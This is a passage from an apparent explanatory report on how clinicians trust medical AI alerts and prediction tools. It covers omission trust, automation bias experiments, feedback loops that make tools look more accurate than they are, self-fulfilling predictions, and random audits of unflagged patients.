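Few of the radiologists said that a negative result made them less careful. At least 24 of the 28 who thought the tool rarely missed important bleeding did not report looking less thoroughly. If their belief was mistaken, they overtrusted the tool but, by their own account, did not rely on it. But people can't easily observe their own attention, and radiologists may not want to admit to careless reading, even in an anonymous survey.

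CONCERN is a score that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate and shows each patient's risk as a green, yellow or red circle. Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed 17 doctors, nurses and other staff who had used it for one to six months (*Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2022). The staff judged its accuracy mainly against their own impressions of their patients. One nurse said she would trust it less if it showed a green circle for a patient she was worried about.

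Her comment shows how a clinician might notice a missed case before the outcome is known. She can do this only if she is already worried, because if she wrongly thought the patient was well, a green circle would match her judgment.

CONCERN and nurses agree partly because the model uses nurses' own records. It includes how often they take vital signs and write notes, because nurses tend to record more when a patient worries them. A nurse's concern can therefore turn the circle yellow or red, and she may then take the colour as independent support for her concern. Some nurses said they had changed what they recorded, or would do so, to bring the score closer to their own view.

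Stories from colleagues also mattered. One doctor said that hearing how the score had helped someone catch a deteriorating patient would carry a lot of weight. Such stories can only be about patients the score flagged. Another doctor described opening the record of any patient whose circle was not green and visiting them if something looked wrong. Staff still see patients with green circles on ordinary rounds, but they have one less reason to look closely.

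Schwartz and colleagues saw no tendency for clinicians to over-rely on the score, and the clinicians readily listed its weaknesses. But the interviewer belonged to the team that developed CONCERN, which could have influenced what clinicians were willing to say. The researchers also relied on interviews and did not observe how often clinicians checked patients with green circles.

### How much reassurance a negative result should give

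In the example of 1,000 patients, the absence of an alert lowers the chance of disease from 10% to 4.7%, so a doctor is right to feel somewhat reassured. She is too reassured only if she overestimates the tool's sensitivity.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for treating a missing alert or a low-risk result as positive evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of how many cases the tool misses. They base the idea partly on signal detection theory, which implies that the more someone trusts a detector, the more they will treat a missing alert as evidence that nothing is there. They add that a low score gives busy people a welcome reason to stop searching.

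Doctors have raised a similar worry. In Fujimori, Liu and colleagues (2022), *Acceptance, Barriers, and Facilitators to Implementing Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Systems*, 14 Japanese emergency doctors tried an alert for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The researchers list overtrust among the concerns that could hinder its use.

Karraz and Shahin distinguish AI omission trust from several older ideas, including automation bias and alert fatigue:

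| | What the clinician responds to | Likely mistake | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A recommendation | Accepting a wrong recommendation | The recommendation |
| Alert fatigue | Many alerts, often of little value | Dismissing a correct alert | The dismissed alert |
| AI omission trust | No alert, or a low-risk result | Failing to look for a case the tool missed | None |

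The first distinction depends on a narrow definition of automation bias, because broader definitions already include the omission errors that follow a missing alert. AI omission trust is therefore part of a known problem, though a separate name for it could be useful if it needs a different remedy.

One remedy for automation bias is to make clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the software's. Karraz and Shahin argue that this cannot work when no alert appears, because there is no moment at which to apply the rule. That is true of software that interrupts staff only when an alert fires. But a radiologist could write down her own reading of every scan before seeing the software's result, whether positive or negative. The table's last entry is also too strong, since many tools store their low scores even if nobody looks at them.

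The two researchers present the idea as an unvalidated proposal. They suggest measuring how often clinicians independently check patients whom the tool rates as low-risk, compared with how often they do so without a tool. In an emergency department with a sepsis alert, for example, researchers could count how often nurses recheck the vital signs of unflagged patients.

To show overtrust, researchers would need to show that checking fell by more than the tool's true accuracy justifies. A fall alone would not be enough, because unflagged patients are at lower risk, and spending less time on them may be one of the reasons for having the tool.

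An experiment with Danish family doctors provides evidence against the idea that negative results from AI generally reassure people too much. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 doctors descriptions of six invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection before and after seeing a test result. Some saw a result from a urine dipstick, a familiar test that changes colour, while others saw one from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history.

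The researchers told both groups that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. With those figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative result divides them by three, so the negative result tells a doctor more. The estimates from the experiment imply these changes for a doctor who starts at 50%:

| Chance of infection | Correct answer | After a dipstick result | After an AI result |
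|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative result | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The doctors used the dipstick almost perfectly. They gave the AI's positive results nearly the right weight but took too little reassurance from its negative ones. On average, they changed their estimates 41% less after an AI result than after a dipstick result, and about a third of those with the AI tool hardly changed them. The doctors who did use the AI also did not account for the extra information in a negative result.

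The doctors were also cautious in their treatment decisions. After a negative result, those with the AI tool were 15 percentage points less likely than those with the dipstick to drop an antibiotic they had planned to prescribe. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick helps to rule out infection, but have no such rule for a new tool.

The experiment tested first impressions of an unfamiliar tool in patients who already had symptoms. The absence of a ward alert might reassure staff much more when they have used the alert for two years and nobody is worried about the patient. Doctors' use of the dipstick shows that they can learn to give a familiar negative result its full weight.

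The doctors' beliefs about the dipstick also count against the idea that experience always produces overtrust. Before the researchers gave them any figures, the doctors estimated its sensitivity at 76% on average, slightly below the published 81%. Their estimates probably came more from teaching and guidelines than from their own patients, but even after years of daily use, they did not believe that the dipstick caught nearly every infection.

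### Wrong reassurance and withheld predictions

Other experiments have tested what happens when software wrongly reports that nothing is there. In Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the researchers showed the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" on each image and read it aloud. They had chosen these results themselves and deliberately labeled four of the cancers "Normal".

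The radiologists missed those four cancers an estimated 2.7% of the time without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time when the AI wrongly reported the images as normal, depending on how the researchers presented its results. They could evidently see the cancers, so the false result must have changed how they looked at the images or interpreted what they saw.

The experiment was very small, with five radiologists in the analysis, so each of these percentages comes from 20 readings. The session without AI always came first. False "abnormal" results also raised unnecessary follow-up, from 51.4% to at least 80.5%, so the radiologists seem to have followed the software whether its result was normal or abnormal.

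An explicit "normal" result is also a stronger message than the absence of an alert. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues that compared readers with and without computer-aided detection. For cancers the software missed, 21% of the readers using it reported cancer, compared with 46% of those working without it. The two groups had different readers, which could account for some of the gap.

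Neither result shows where the trust came from. Bernstein and colleagues told the radiologists that each program had an AUROC above 0.85, which may have been enough to make them trust it. They also presented the three sessions as tests of three different programs, so the radiologists had little chance to build trust in any one of them.

Software can also abstain, which means it makes no prediction, positive or negative, about whether the disease is present. A missing alert on a ward is closer to a negative result, because it usually means that the score was low. However, clinicians may not distinguish between abstentions and negative results.

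*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or together, and the clinicians decided whether to treat each condition.

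The clinicians had no AI for the first three cases. For the next six, 125 of them saw predictions for all three conditions. The other 134 saw the same predictions, except for those that the researchers knew to be mostly wrong. A message that the model "defers to you" replaced each of these. These clinicians first had to confirm that the message could appear whether or not the model had predicted the condition.

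For the conditions with mostly wrong predictions, the results were as follows:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. For example, when a patient had heart failure and the software would have wrongly rated it unlikely, clinicians did no better with that prediction hidden.

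The clinicians may have taken the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that an abstention didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues offer another explanation, that the predictions still on the screen drew attention away from the missing one. A doctor who sees that pneumonia is likely may treat the pneumonia and think less about the heart. This would lead to missed treatments even if doctors didn't take the missing prediction as reassurance.

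The clinicians' difficulty ratings fit the second explanation better. They rated cases slightly harder when the software withheld predictions than when they had no AI, which would be odd if they had felt reassured. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also explain some of the extra missed treatments.

Experience with decision-support tools may have helped. Abstention raised missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, compared with 2 points among those who had. The experienced group should have done worse if using these tools always led people to infer too much from a tool's silence. But the researchers did not test the difference between the groups statistically, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

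### How trust could feed on itself

If trust does reduce checking, it can also remove the evidence that would correct it. Suppose that the hospital in the example sees the same mix of 1,000 patients each year and always learns about the 60 cases that the tool flags. In the first year, staff check enough unflagged patients to discover 20% of the 40 missed cases. They are pleased with the tool and check less the next year, and less again the year after:

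| Year | Missed cases that come to light | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent risk of an unflagged patient | Cases nobody hears about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (20%) | 88% | 1 in 106 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 (10%) | 94% | 1 in 213 | 36 |
| 3 | 2 (5%) | 97% | 1 in 425 | 38 |

The tool's sensitivity stays at 60%, and each year about 1 in 21 unflagged patients has the disease. The tool seems to improve only because staff look for missed cases less often.

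Even a small rise in apparent sensitivity, from 88% to 94%, could change how often doctors test unflagged patients, because it halves the apparent risk that such a patient has the disease. Doctors decide whom to test partly by how likely they think the disease is, and one who tests in proportion to that apparent risk would halve her testing of these patients.

The loop can also stay level or run the other way, depending on how strongly staff react to the missed cases they hear about. In the table, each missed case they hear about in one year leads them to find 1.25% of the missed cases in the next, so eight known cases lead to 10%, and four lead to 5%. If each known case led them to find 2.5%, eight would lead to 20% again, and the share found would stay the same from year to year. If each led them to find 4%, the share would rise from 20% to 32% and then to 51%, and apparent sensitivity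 would fall from 88% to 75%.

The outcome therefore depends on how people react to the missed cases they do hear about. After a patient died following a missed infection, staff might test widely for months. But if they blamed the doctor and never looked up the score, the death would not reduce their trust in the tool.

Staff also learn of some missed cases without checking, because the patient becomes visibly ill on the same ward. Suppose this happens with half of them. Even if staff stopped checking unflagged patients altogether, they would still learn of about 20 of the 40 missed cases, so apparent sensitivity could not rise above 75%. If they had previously found 20% of the other missed cases by checking, apparent sensitivity would have started at 71%, and the loop would add only four percentage points. The loop could do much more harm when a disease develops slowly or is diagnosed at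 a different hospital.

People with long memories would also be slower to change their minds. After three years, the staff described in the table have heard of 180 flagged cases and 14 missed ones. Someone who remembered all of them would estimate the tool's sensitivity at 93%, not 97%.

### Evidence on trust over time

To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to follow the same clinicians as they gain experience with a tool. The doctors in the Danish experiment and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study each finished in about 20 minutes. The CONCERN researchers spoke to each person once, so they could not compare a nurse's trust in her first month with her trust in her sixth.

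Trials of decision support often ignore this kind of change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in which an algorithm helped people make decisions, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 (18.6%) dealt with the possibility that people would behave differently as they got used to the algorithm.

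Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that such trials could measure. They define them by what happens to patients, but the same definitions work for how often doctors check people. Imagine a trial that recorded what share of the tool's missed cases doctors tested:

| Doctors' experience of the tool | Missed cases they test |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 20% |
| Have it today for the first time | 16% |
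| Have had it for a year | 8% |
| Had it for a year and lost it today | 14% |

The *immediate effect* compares doctors on their first day with the tool with those who never had it. In this example, it is a fall of 4 percentage points in testing of these patients. The *habituation effect* compares a year's use with a first day's use and is a further fall of 8 points. Together they make up the *global effect*, a fall of 12 points. The *skilling effect* compares doctors who have just lost the tool with those who never had it. Here it is a fall of 6 points, so a year with the tool would have left doctors less likely to test these patients even after losing it.

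The trust-and-checking loop predicts a habituation effect like this one. A trial that measured only the global effect could not show whether doctors became less careful with experience or checked less from the first day because of the tool's reputation or a new hospital rule.

To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some doctors the tool throughout a trial and others never, while the rest start or stop using it at different times. A common alternative randomizes patients, so each doctor sees the algorithm's advice for some patients but not others. But what a doctor learns from patients with advice can change how she treats those without it, so their care no longer shows how she would act if she had never used the tool. In simulations, randomizing by patient gave misleading results when automation bias or alert fatigue grew over time, or when doctors gradually learned how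 far to rely on the algorithm.

Those simulations assumed that behaviour would change, so they are not evidence that clinicians' behaviour does. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people more sceptical later. They also cite a field experiment with a judge who decided whether to release defendants before trial. It found no sign that seeing an algorithm's advice in earlier cases affected the judge's later decisions, though its researchers acknowledged that it might have been too small to detect an effect.

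Another difficulty in running a trial of the loop is that researchers would have to know which unflagged patients had the disease, including those no doctor tested. Otherwise, when doctors became less watchful, the researchers would miss the same cases the doctors did. The researchers would also have to ask the doctors how many cases they thought the tool missed, because a heavier workload could reduce checking without any change in trust.

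### When false alarms produce distrust

Clinicians may never come to trust the tool. In the example, 60% of alerts are false, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the first five alerts a doctor sees will be wrong. If staff learn of one in ten missed cases, they will know of 90 false alarms and 4 missed cases after the first 1,000 patients. Almost every mistake they see will be a false alarm, and early mistakes may affect their opinion most.

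In the radiologists' survey, 22 of the 65 agreed that the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits, and only 19 would recommend keeping it. Calcium deposits and blurring on the scans caused many of these alarms. One radiologist asked the practice to remove AI completely. People with such a low opinion of a tool may not be reassured when it gives no alert, and they would then go on checking unflagged patients as they did before they had it.

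False alarms can also cause alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after seeing many of little value. Suppose tired staff investigate only half of the flagged patients who have the disease, and so learn about 30 of those 60 cases. If they still discover 8 of the 40 missed cases, apparent sensitivity falls from 88% to 79%. This is closer to the true sensitivity of 60%, but only because staff have stopped following up half the cases the tool caught.

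Alert fatigue does not necessarily protect unflagged patients, because each false alarm takes up time that staff could have spent on other patients. A nurse who has answered six useless alerts may not have time to examine a quiet patient with no alert, even if she distrusts the tool. She would then check unflagged patients less often and learn of fewer cases the tool missed, just as if she had trusted it.

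Raising the alert threshold, the usual remedy for false alarms, can make the problem with missed cases worse. Suppose the tool now flags 75 of 1,000 patients, and 45 of them have the disease. The alerts are right 60% of the time instead of 40%, so staff who had complained about them would probably be pleased. But the tool now misses 55 cases instead of 40. If staff learn of one in ten missed cases, they will hear of only one or two more than before, and a tool that catches 45% of cases will appear to catch 89%.

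## How care triggered by an alert can seem to confirm it

Clinicians learn far more about the patients a tool flags than about the rest, but even what they learn about flagged patients can mislead them. An alert changes a patient's care, which can then change the recorded diagnosis or the patient's outcome. Einhorn and Hogarth's 1978 model included this possibility.

*Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) gives an example of a wicked learning environment, taken from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. A doctor in the early twentieth century often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. Each success would have made him surer of his intuition, which is the danger Hogarth sees in misleading feedback.

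Following up every patient on the ward would not have shown this doctor his mistake, because he would have found more typhoid among the patients he had picked out than among the others, just as a skilled diagnostician would. He could have discovered it only by recording whom he suspected and then not touching some of those patients' tongues.

### More tests, and more disease on record

An alert can increase the number of recorded cases even when no more patients are ill. In their 2026 validation of the updated Epic model, Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if the patient had a culture taken and received at least two doses of antibiotics, both of which staff often order in response to a sepsis alert.

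If the 58-year-old whose fever set off a false alarm had also been dehydrated, and his kidney tests had worsened for a day, he could have met the criteria for sepsis because staff had acted on the alert and given him antibiotics. A man with the same fever and kidney results but no alert or antibiotics would not have met them. Researchers at Tufts and Mass General Brigham avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff, which a hospital cannot do once its alerts are in use.

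The example of 1,000 patients shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that one in ten of the 900 patients without the disease has a borderline abnormality that doctors would record as disease if they tested for it. The tool cannot detect this abnormality, so it is equally common in flagged and unflagged patients. Staff test every flagged patient and one in ten of the others:

| Patients without the disease | Number | With a borderline abnormality | Recorded as having the disease |
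|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Unflagged | 810 | 81 | about 8 |

Staff now see 69 of the 150 alerts confirmed, or 46% instead of 40%. They also know of about 12 cases among unflagged patients, so apparent sensitivity is 85%. But if borderline abnormalities count as disease, there are 190 cases in all and the tool flagged 69 of them, so its true sensitivity is 36%.

Some of the extra diagnoses may help patients, since alerts are meant to find disease that staff would otherwise miss. But clinicians are wrong to credit the tool with identifying those patients when the same tests would have found just as much disease among patients it did not flag.

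A prostate biopsy can seem to confirm the alert that prompted it even if the alert was uninformative. In the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, biopsies found cancer in about 15% of the men with normal screening results. If a worthless test had flagged some of these men at random, biopsies would still have found cancer in about one in seven of them.

Alerts can affect diagnosis codes in the same way. A doctor who has just read a kidney-injury alert may be more likely to record a slight rise in creatinine as kidney injury. If the hospital then checks its tool against those codes, some alerts could be counted as correct because they influenced the diagnosis.

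*Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* simulates how uneven diagnosis distorts medical knowledge over time. When doctors diagnose severe cases more readily than mild ones, studies of diagnosed patients underestimate how common and varied the disease is. Doctors who learn from those studies may then overlook even more mild cases. The simulations concern diagnosis in general, so they support the argument about alerts only indirectly.

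### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

A prediction can also change what happens to the patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre wants to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. It builds a tool that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients radiotherapy would have helped.

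Suppose the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones:

| | Alive at six months when everyone has radiotherapy | Alive at six months when the tool guides treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Both groups | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| AUROC of the tool | 0.60 | 0.71 |

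Twenty more patients die, yet the tool's AUROC improves. The AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to give different scores to people who will and won't have the outcome. It rises here because the two groups' chances of survival have moved further apart. A doctor at the centre would notice that 80% of patients with a poor forecast now die within six months, up from 60%, and might well trust the tool more.

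van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under fairly ordinary conditions. In their setting, a tool divides patients into two groups, and doctors who used to treat everyone or no one now treat only one group. The other conditions are that the mix of patients stays the same and that neither group's outcome is certain. Only one group's care changes, so only that group's outcomes can change.

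If the treatment never does harm and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the gap in outcomes between the groups cannot shrink. Either patients with a poor outlook lose a treatment that might have helped, or those with a good outlook gain one. The AUROC therefore stays the same or rises, even if patients with a poor outlook are harmed by losing a treatment that worked. This is true however well the tool performed on old records, so even an excellent external validation cannot rule out this kind of harm.

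The researchers also calculated results for a range of treatment effects. Even when the effects were not extreme, some harmful tools had a stable or rising AUROC, and in some cases it rose by more than 0.1. However, the researchers used no patient data, and real doctors seldom treat everyone or no one. Their results show that a tool can discriminate well and still cause harm, but not how often this happens.

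Doctors sometimes use predictions to limit treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that would probably be futile. Withholding treatment may be right for many of these patients, but their deaths without it cannot show that the decision was correct.

Cost can have the same effect as concern about side effects. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, the surgeon Ewen Harrison imagines a hospital with a tool that predicts recovery after knee replacement. Doctors plan to give intensive rehabilitation to the patients who would benefit from it, but places are limited, so they give it mainly to those with the best forecasts. The others get less physiotherapy and recover slowly, as the tool predicted.

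Checking the tool's calibration instead would reveal the change at the cancer centre. A tool is well calibrated if its predicted percentages match what happens, so that 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. The centre's tool was trained on data from years when everyone had radiotherapy, and it still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, although their actual survival has dropped to 20%.

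van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a tool that was calibrated before doctors used it can stay calibrated only if its use makes no difference to outcomes. Either treatment did not change, or it changed only for patients whom it could not affect. Good calibration after launch is therefore a poor sign that a tool is helping, and bad calibration could mean that patients are doing better than predicted.

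### Correct warnings that look false

A warning that leads to successful treatment can remove the evidence that it was right. Suppose that none of the 1,000 patients has sepsis yet, but that 100 will develop it without early treatment. The tool flags 60 of them, and prompt antibiotics prevent sepsis in 20 of the 60. Those 20 patients now look like false alarms:

| | No sepsis prevented | Sepsis prevented in 20 flagged patients |
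|---|---|---|
| Alerts that staff see confirmed | 60 of 150 (40%) | 40 of 150 (27%) |
| Apparent sensitivity if one in ten missed cases comes to light | 94% | 91% |
| Apparent sensitivity if every missed case comes to light | 60% | 50% |

The tool is equally good in both columns. Its alerts look much less reliable in the second, but its apparent sensitivity barely changes as long as most missed cases stay hidden. Successful treatment could therefore strengthen the belief that a tool raises many false alarms but rarely misses a case. A hospital that found every case would instead underestimate the tool's sensitivity.

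Good care can hide missed cases too. A nurse may worry about a feverish patient with a low score and persuade the doctor to start antibiotics, which stop the infection before it damages any organs. The record then shows a low score and no sepsis, so the tool appears to have been right not to flag the patient. The more often staff catch patients the tool missed, the more reliable its low scores look.

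van Amsterdam and colleagues call a tool "beneficial self-defeating" when its use helps patients but lowers its AUROC. In their simplified setting, a change in the AUROC means different things depending on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Before the tool, doctors treated | With the tool, doctors treat only | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
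| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre is in the first row. A sepsis alert that leads to new and effective treatment is closest to the last row, where a falling AUROC is a good sign. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, points out in comments for the Science Media Centre that a hospital could withdraw a useful tool because its measured performance had dropped. But a drop can also mean that the tool is a poor fit for the hospital's patients, and the AUROC alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

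### When altered records train the next model

Developers update predictive tools as patients and treatments change, but the newest records come from patients whose care the tool has already influenced. If the cancer centre retrained its tool on recent patients, the predicted survival for fast-growing tumours would fall from 40% to 20%. Predictions would then match outcomes, so the tool would pass its next calibration check. The recent records would not show that twice as many of these patients used to survive.

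In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) ran an early simulation of repeated retraining. They used the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death, and trained models to predict who would die. When a model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die and the simulated doctor trusted it, they changed the record to a death, as though the doctor had switched the patient to palliative care. They then updated the model with the altered records and repeated the process.

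The researchers began with a false positive rate of 20%, so the model wrongly predicted death for one in five survivors. When doctors always trusted the model, the rate kept climbing over about 50 updates. The AUROC stayed steady because the model's ranking of patients barely changed, but more and more survivors fell on the wrong side of its threshold. The researchers reset the threshold after every update to bring the rate back to 20%, but this failed because the altered records counted many of the wrong predictions as correct.

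The false positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the newest records, and more slowly when the older, accurate records stayed in the training data. In one comparison, a model not updated since 1997 did better than one retrained every year on altered records, although yearly retraining was clearly better when the records were accurate.

Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors who trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. This scepticism slowed the deterioration of one type of model but not of another, whose errors did not show up in the data the simulated doctors used to judge it.

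To detect the loop, Adam and colleagues suggest checking whether the tool's apparent sensitivity, the share of recorded cases that it had flagged, rises significantly after launch. If it rose from 60% to 80%, the tool could be creating some of the cases it appears to catch, though a hospital might see the increase as a success.

The remedy that worked best was to exclude every patient the model had flagged from the new training data. The only new examples of the outcome are then the cases the model missed. This is feasible when the outcome is death in intensive care, which staff always record. A hospital with a sepsis tool would have very few new examples, because most missed cases of sepsis are never discovered.

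Adam and colleagues describe their work as a worst-case analysis. In a single round of the simulation, if the tool had a false positive rate of 20% and clinicians trusted it completely, 180 of the 900 patients in every 1,000 who would otherwise survive would die, raising mortality from 10% to 28%. Any hospital would notice such a rise, but it might miss a much weaker effect spread over several years, or extra borderline diagnoses in patients who stay alive.

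Later work allows for doctors who improve on the model. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) consider a company that trains a diagnostic model on doctors' diagnoses, gives the model to those doctors, and retrains it on the diagnoses they make with its help. The model can change the recorded diagnosis but not the patient's illness. Each version is better than the last if doctors correct more of the model's errors than they introduce, and worse if the model misleads them.

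In both cases, the process can settle where the model and the doctors using it perform equally well. The company cannot tell whether that level of performance is good or bad, because it measures the model by how well it matches the doctors.

Sühr and colleagues tested the idea with 1,408 people, who each solved ten puzzles about packing the most valuable items into a bag without exceeding a weight limit. Poor suggestions from a model made people do worse than they did alone, but people still improved on many of the models. The results implied that a model starting between 72% and 92% of the best possible value would settle at about 92% after repeated retraining.

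This result is more hopeful than that of the intensive-care simulation, although the puzzles were much easier to check than a diagnosis. Participants could add up the value of their own answer and compare it with the model's, while a doctor deciding whether an unflagged patient has early sepsis has no such total. Even so, participants sometimes submitted a worse answer than the model had suggested.

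### Which tools are exposed

Many diagnostic tools largely avoid these problems because later treatment cannot change what they detect. If software flags bleeding on a CT scan of the head, for example, nothing the radiologist does afterward can change whether the blood was there at the time of the scan. Simpson considers self-fulfilling predictions less of a concern for diagnostic tools as hospitals now use them, and adds that approval processes already examine how often such tools give false positives and false negatives. He also said in April 2025 that the NHS did not yet use outcome-prediction models very widely.

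That argument covers treatment but not extra testing. A flag can still lead a radiologist to call a doubtful shadow a small bleed, or a urologist to find a harmless cancer. The risk is smaller when every patient gets the same reference standard test and the person who interprets it does not know the tool's result.

A creatinine result from three days after a kidney-injury alert can reflect what staff did in response, unlike a result from the blood sample that set off the alert.

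Alerts for sepsis and kidney injury can lead clinicians to diagnose extra cases, which makes the alerts look more accurate, or to prevent cases, which makes them look less accurate. Neglect is less likely to make these alerts come true, because they usually prompt more care. Scores for general deterioration have a further weakness if the hospital counts a move to intensive care as deterioration. A doctor who moves a flagged patient there as a precaution then makes the alert seem correct, even if the patient was never in danger.

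Predictions of death or poor recovery are the most likely to be self-fulfilling, especially when doctors use them to decide whether to continue treatment. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because a tool predicts no recovery, the patient's death will match the prediction whether or not the patient could have recovered.

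## Counterfactual review: finding the cases a tool missed

To find the cases its tool misses, a hospital has to look at patients who had no alert. In a counterfactual review, reviewers consider what staff would have found or done if an alert had led them to investigate one of these patients. They first establish whether the patient had the condition. They then judge whether an alert would have changed the patient's care, which is harder because nobody can observe what would have happened.

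### A name without a settled protocol

Searches of the web and of medical and computing databases up to October 2026 found no published protocol called "counterfactual review". The closest is a Dutch plan for evaluating a tool that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria, so that doctors can skip cultures that are very unlikely to find any. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* (Schinkel, Reijers and colleagues, 2026) explains how experts will judge the harm that each of the tool's missed cases could have caused. Schinkel and colleagues knew of no earlier published protocol that did this, and they do not yet report results.

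Statisticians use "counterfactual" for a different task. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) deals with predicting patients' outcomes under a different treatment policy, such as their risk of disease if they had never taken statins. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) tests ways of checking such predictions in simulations. These methods adjust existing records and do not involve looking for undiagnosed patients.

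Counterfactual review also overlaps with ordinary quality control. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues propose a process that guides an auditor through the errors an algorithm might make in a particular clinical task. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes spot checks in which experts examine some of a tool's results. The experts may choose cases at random, focus on riskier types of case, or follow up problems staff report. Staff reports are unlikely to reveal many missed cases, because staff have to suspect a miss before they can report it.

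Four practices can help a hospital find missed cases:

| Practice | Where reviewers start | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | A random sample of unflagged patients | What share of cases the tool misses |
| Working back | A late diagnosis, a return visit or a death | Which missed cases led to harm, and why |
| Silent running | Scores that staff cannot see | How accurate the tool is before it affects care |
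| Comparison group | Similar patients whose staff see no alerts | Whether alerts change what staff find |

### A random audit of unflagged patients

Suppose the hospital in the example of 1,000 patients lists its 850 unflagged patients, including those who have gone home, and a computer picks 200 at random. The reviewers define the disease in advance and decide how soon after the score it must appear to count as a missed case. They then apply the same reference standard to all 200 patients without seeing the scores.

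They find 9 cases, which is 4.5% of the sample. At that rate, 850 patients would include about 38 missed cases. Adding the 60 cases that the tool flagged gives a total of about 98, so the tool's estimated sensitivity is 60/98, or 61%.

Another random sample might have contained more or fewer cases. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 2.4% to 8.3%, which corresponds to 20 to 71 missed cases and a sensitivity of 75% to 46%. Even 75% is well below the apparent sensitivity of 94%.

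Reviewing more patients narrows the range, but slowly:

| Unflagged patients reviewed | Cases found | Estimated missed cases among 850 | Estimated sensitivity | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 43 | 59% | 39% to 77% |
| 200 | 9 | 38 | 61% | 46% to 75% |
| 400 | 19 | 40 | 60% | 49% to 70% |

Even if the reviewers found no cases in 200 patients, the tool could be missing some. The rule of three approximates the upper limit of the miss rate as 3 divided by the number of patients reviewed, which is 1.5% here. The tool could therefore be missing about 13 cases among the 850 patients, and its sensitivity could be as low as 82%.

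Random selection keeps doctors' suspicions from influencing who gets checked, but it does not fix a weak reference standard. Reviewers who only read old notes will overlook disease that nobody tested for. If half the missed cases left no trace in the notes, reviewers would find four or five cases instead of nine, and sensitivity would appear to be about 76%.

Clinicians may also disagree with the official definition of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, which compared when they would treat patients to when sepsis began under the Sepsis-3 definition. A hospital that audits a sepsis tool should therefore report how the audit's results change with the definition.

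### Audits in a laboratory, a GP system and a scanning department

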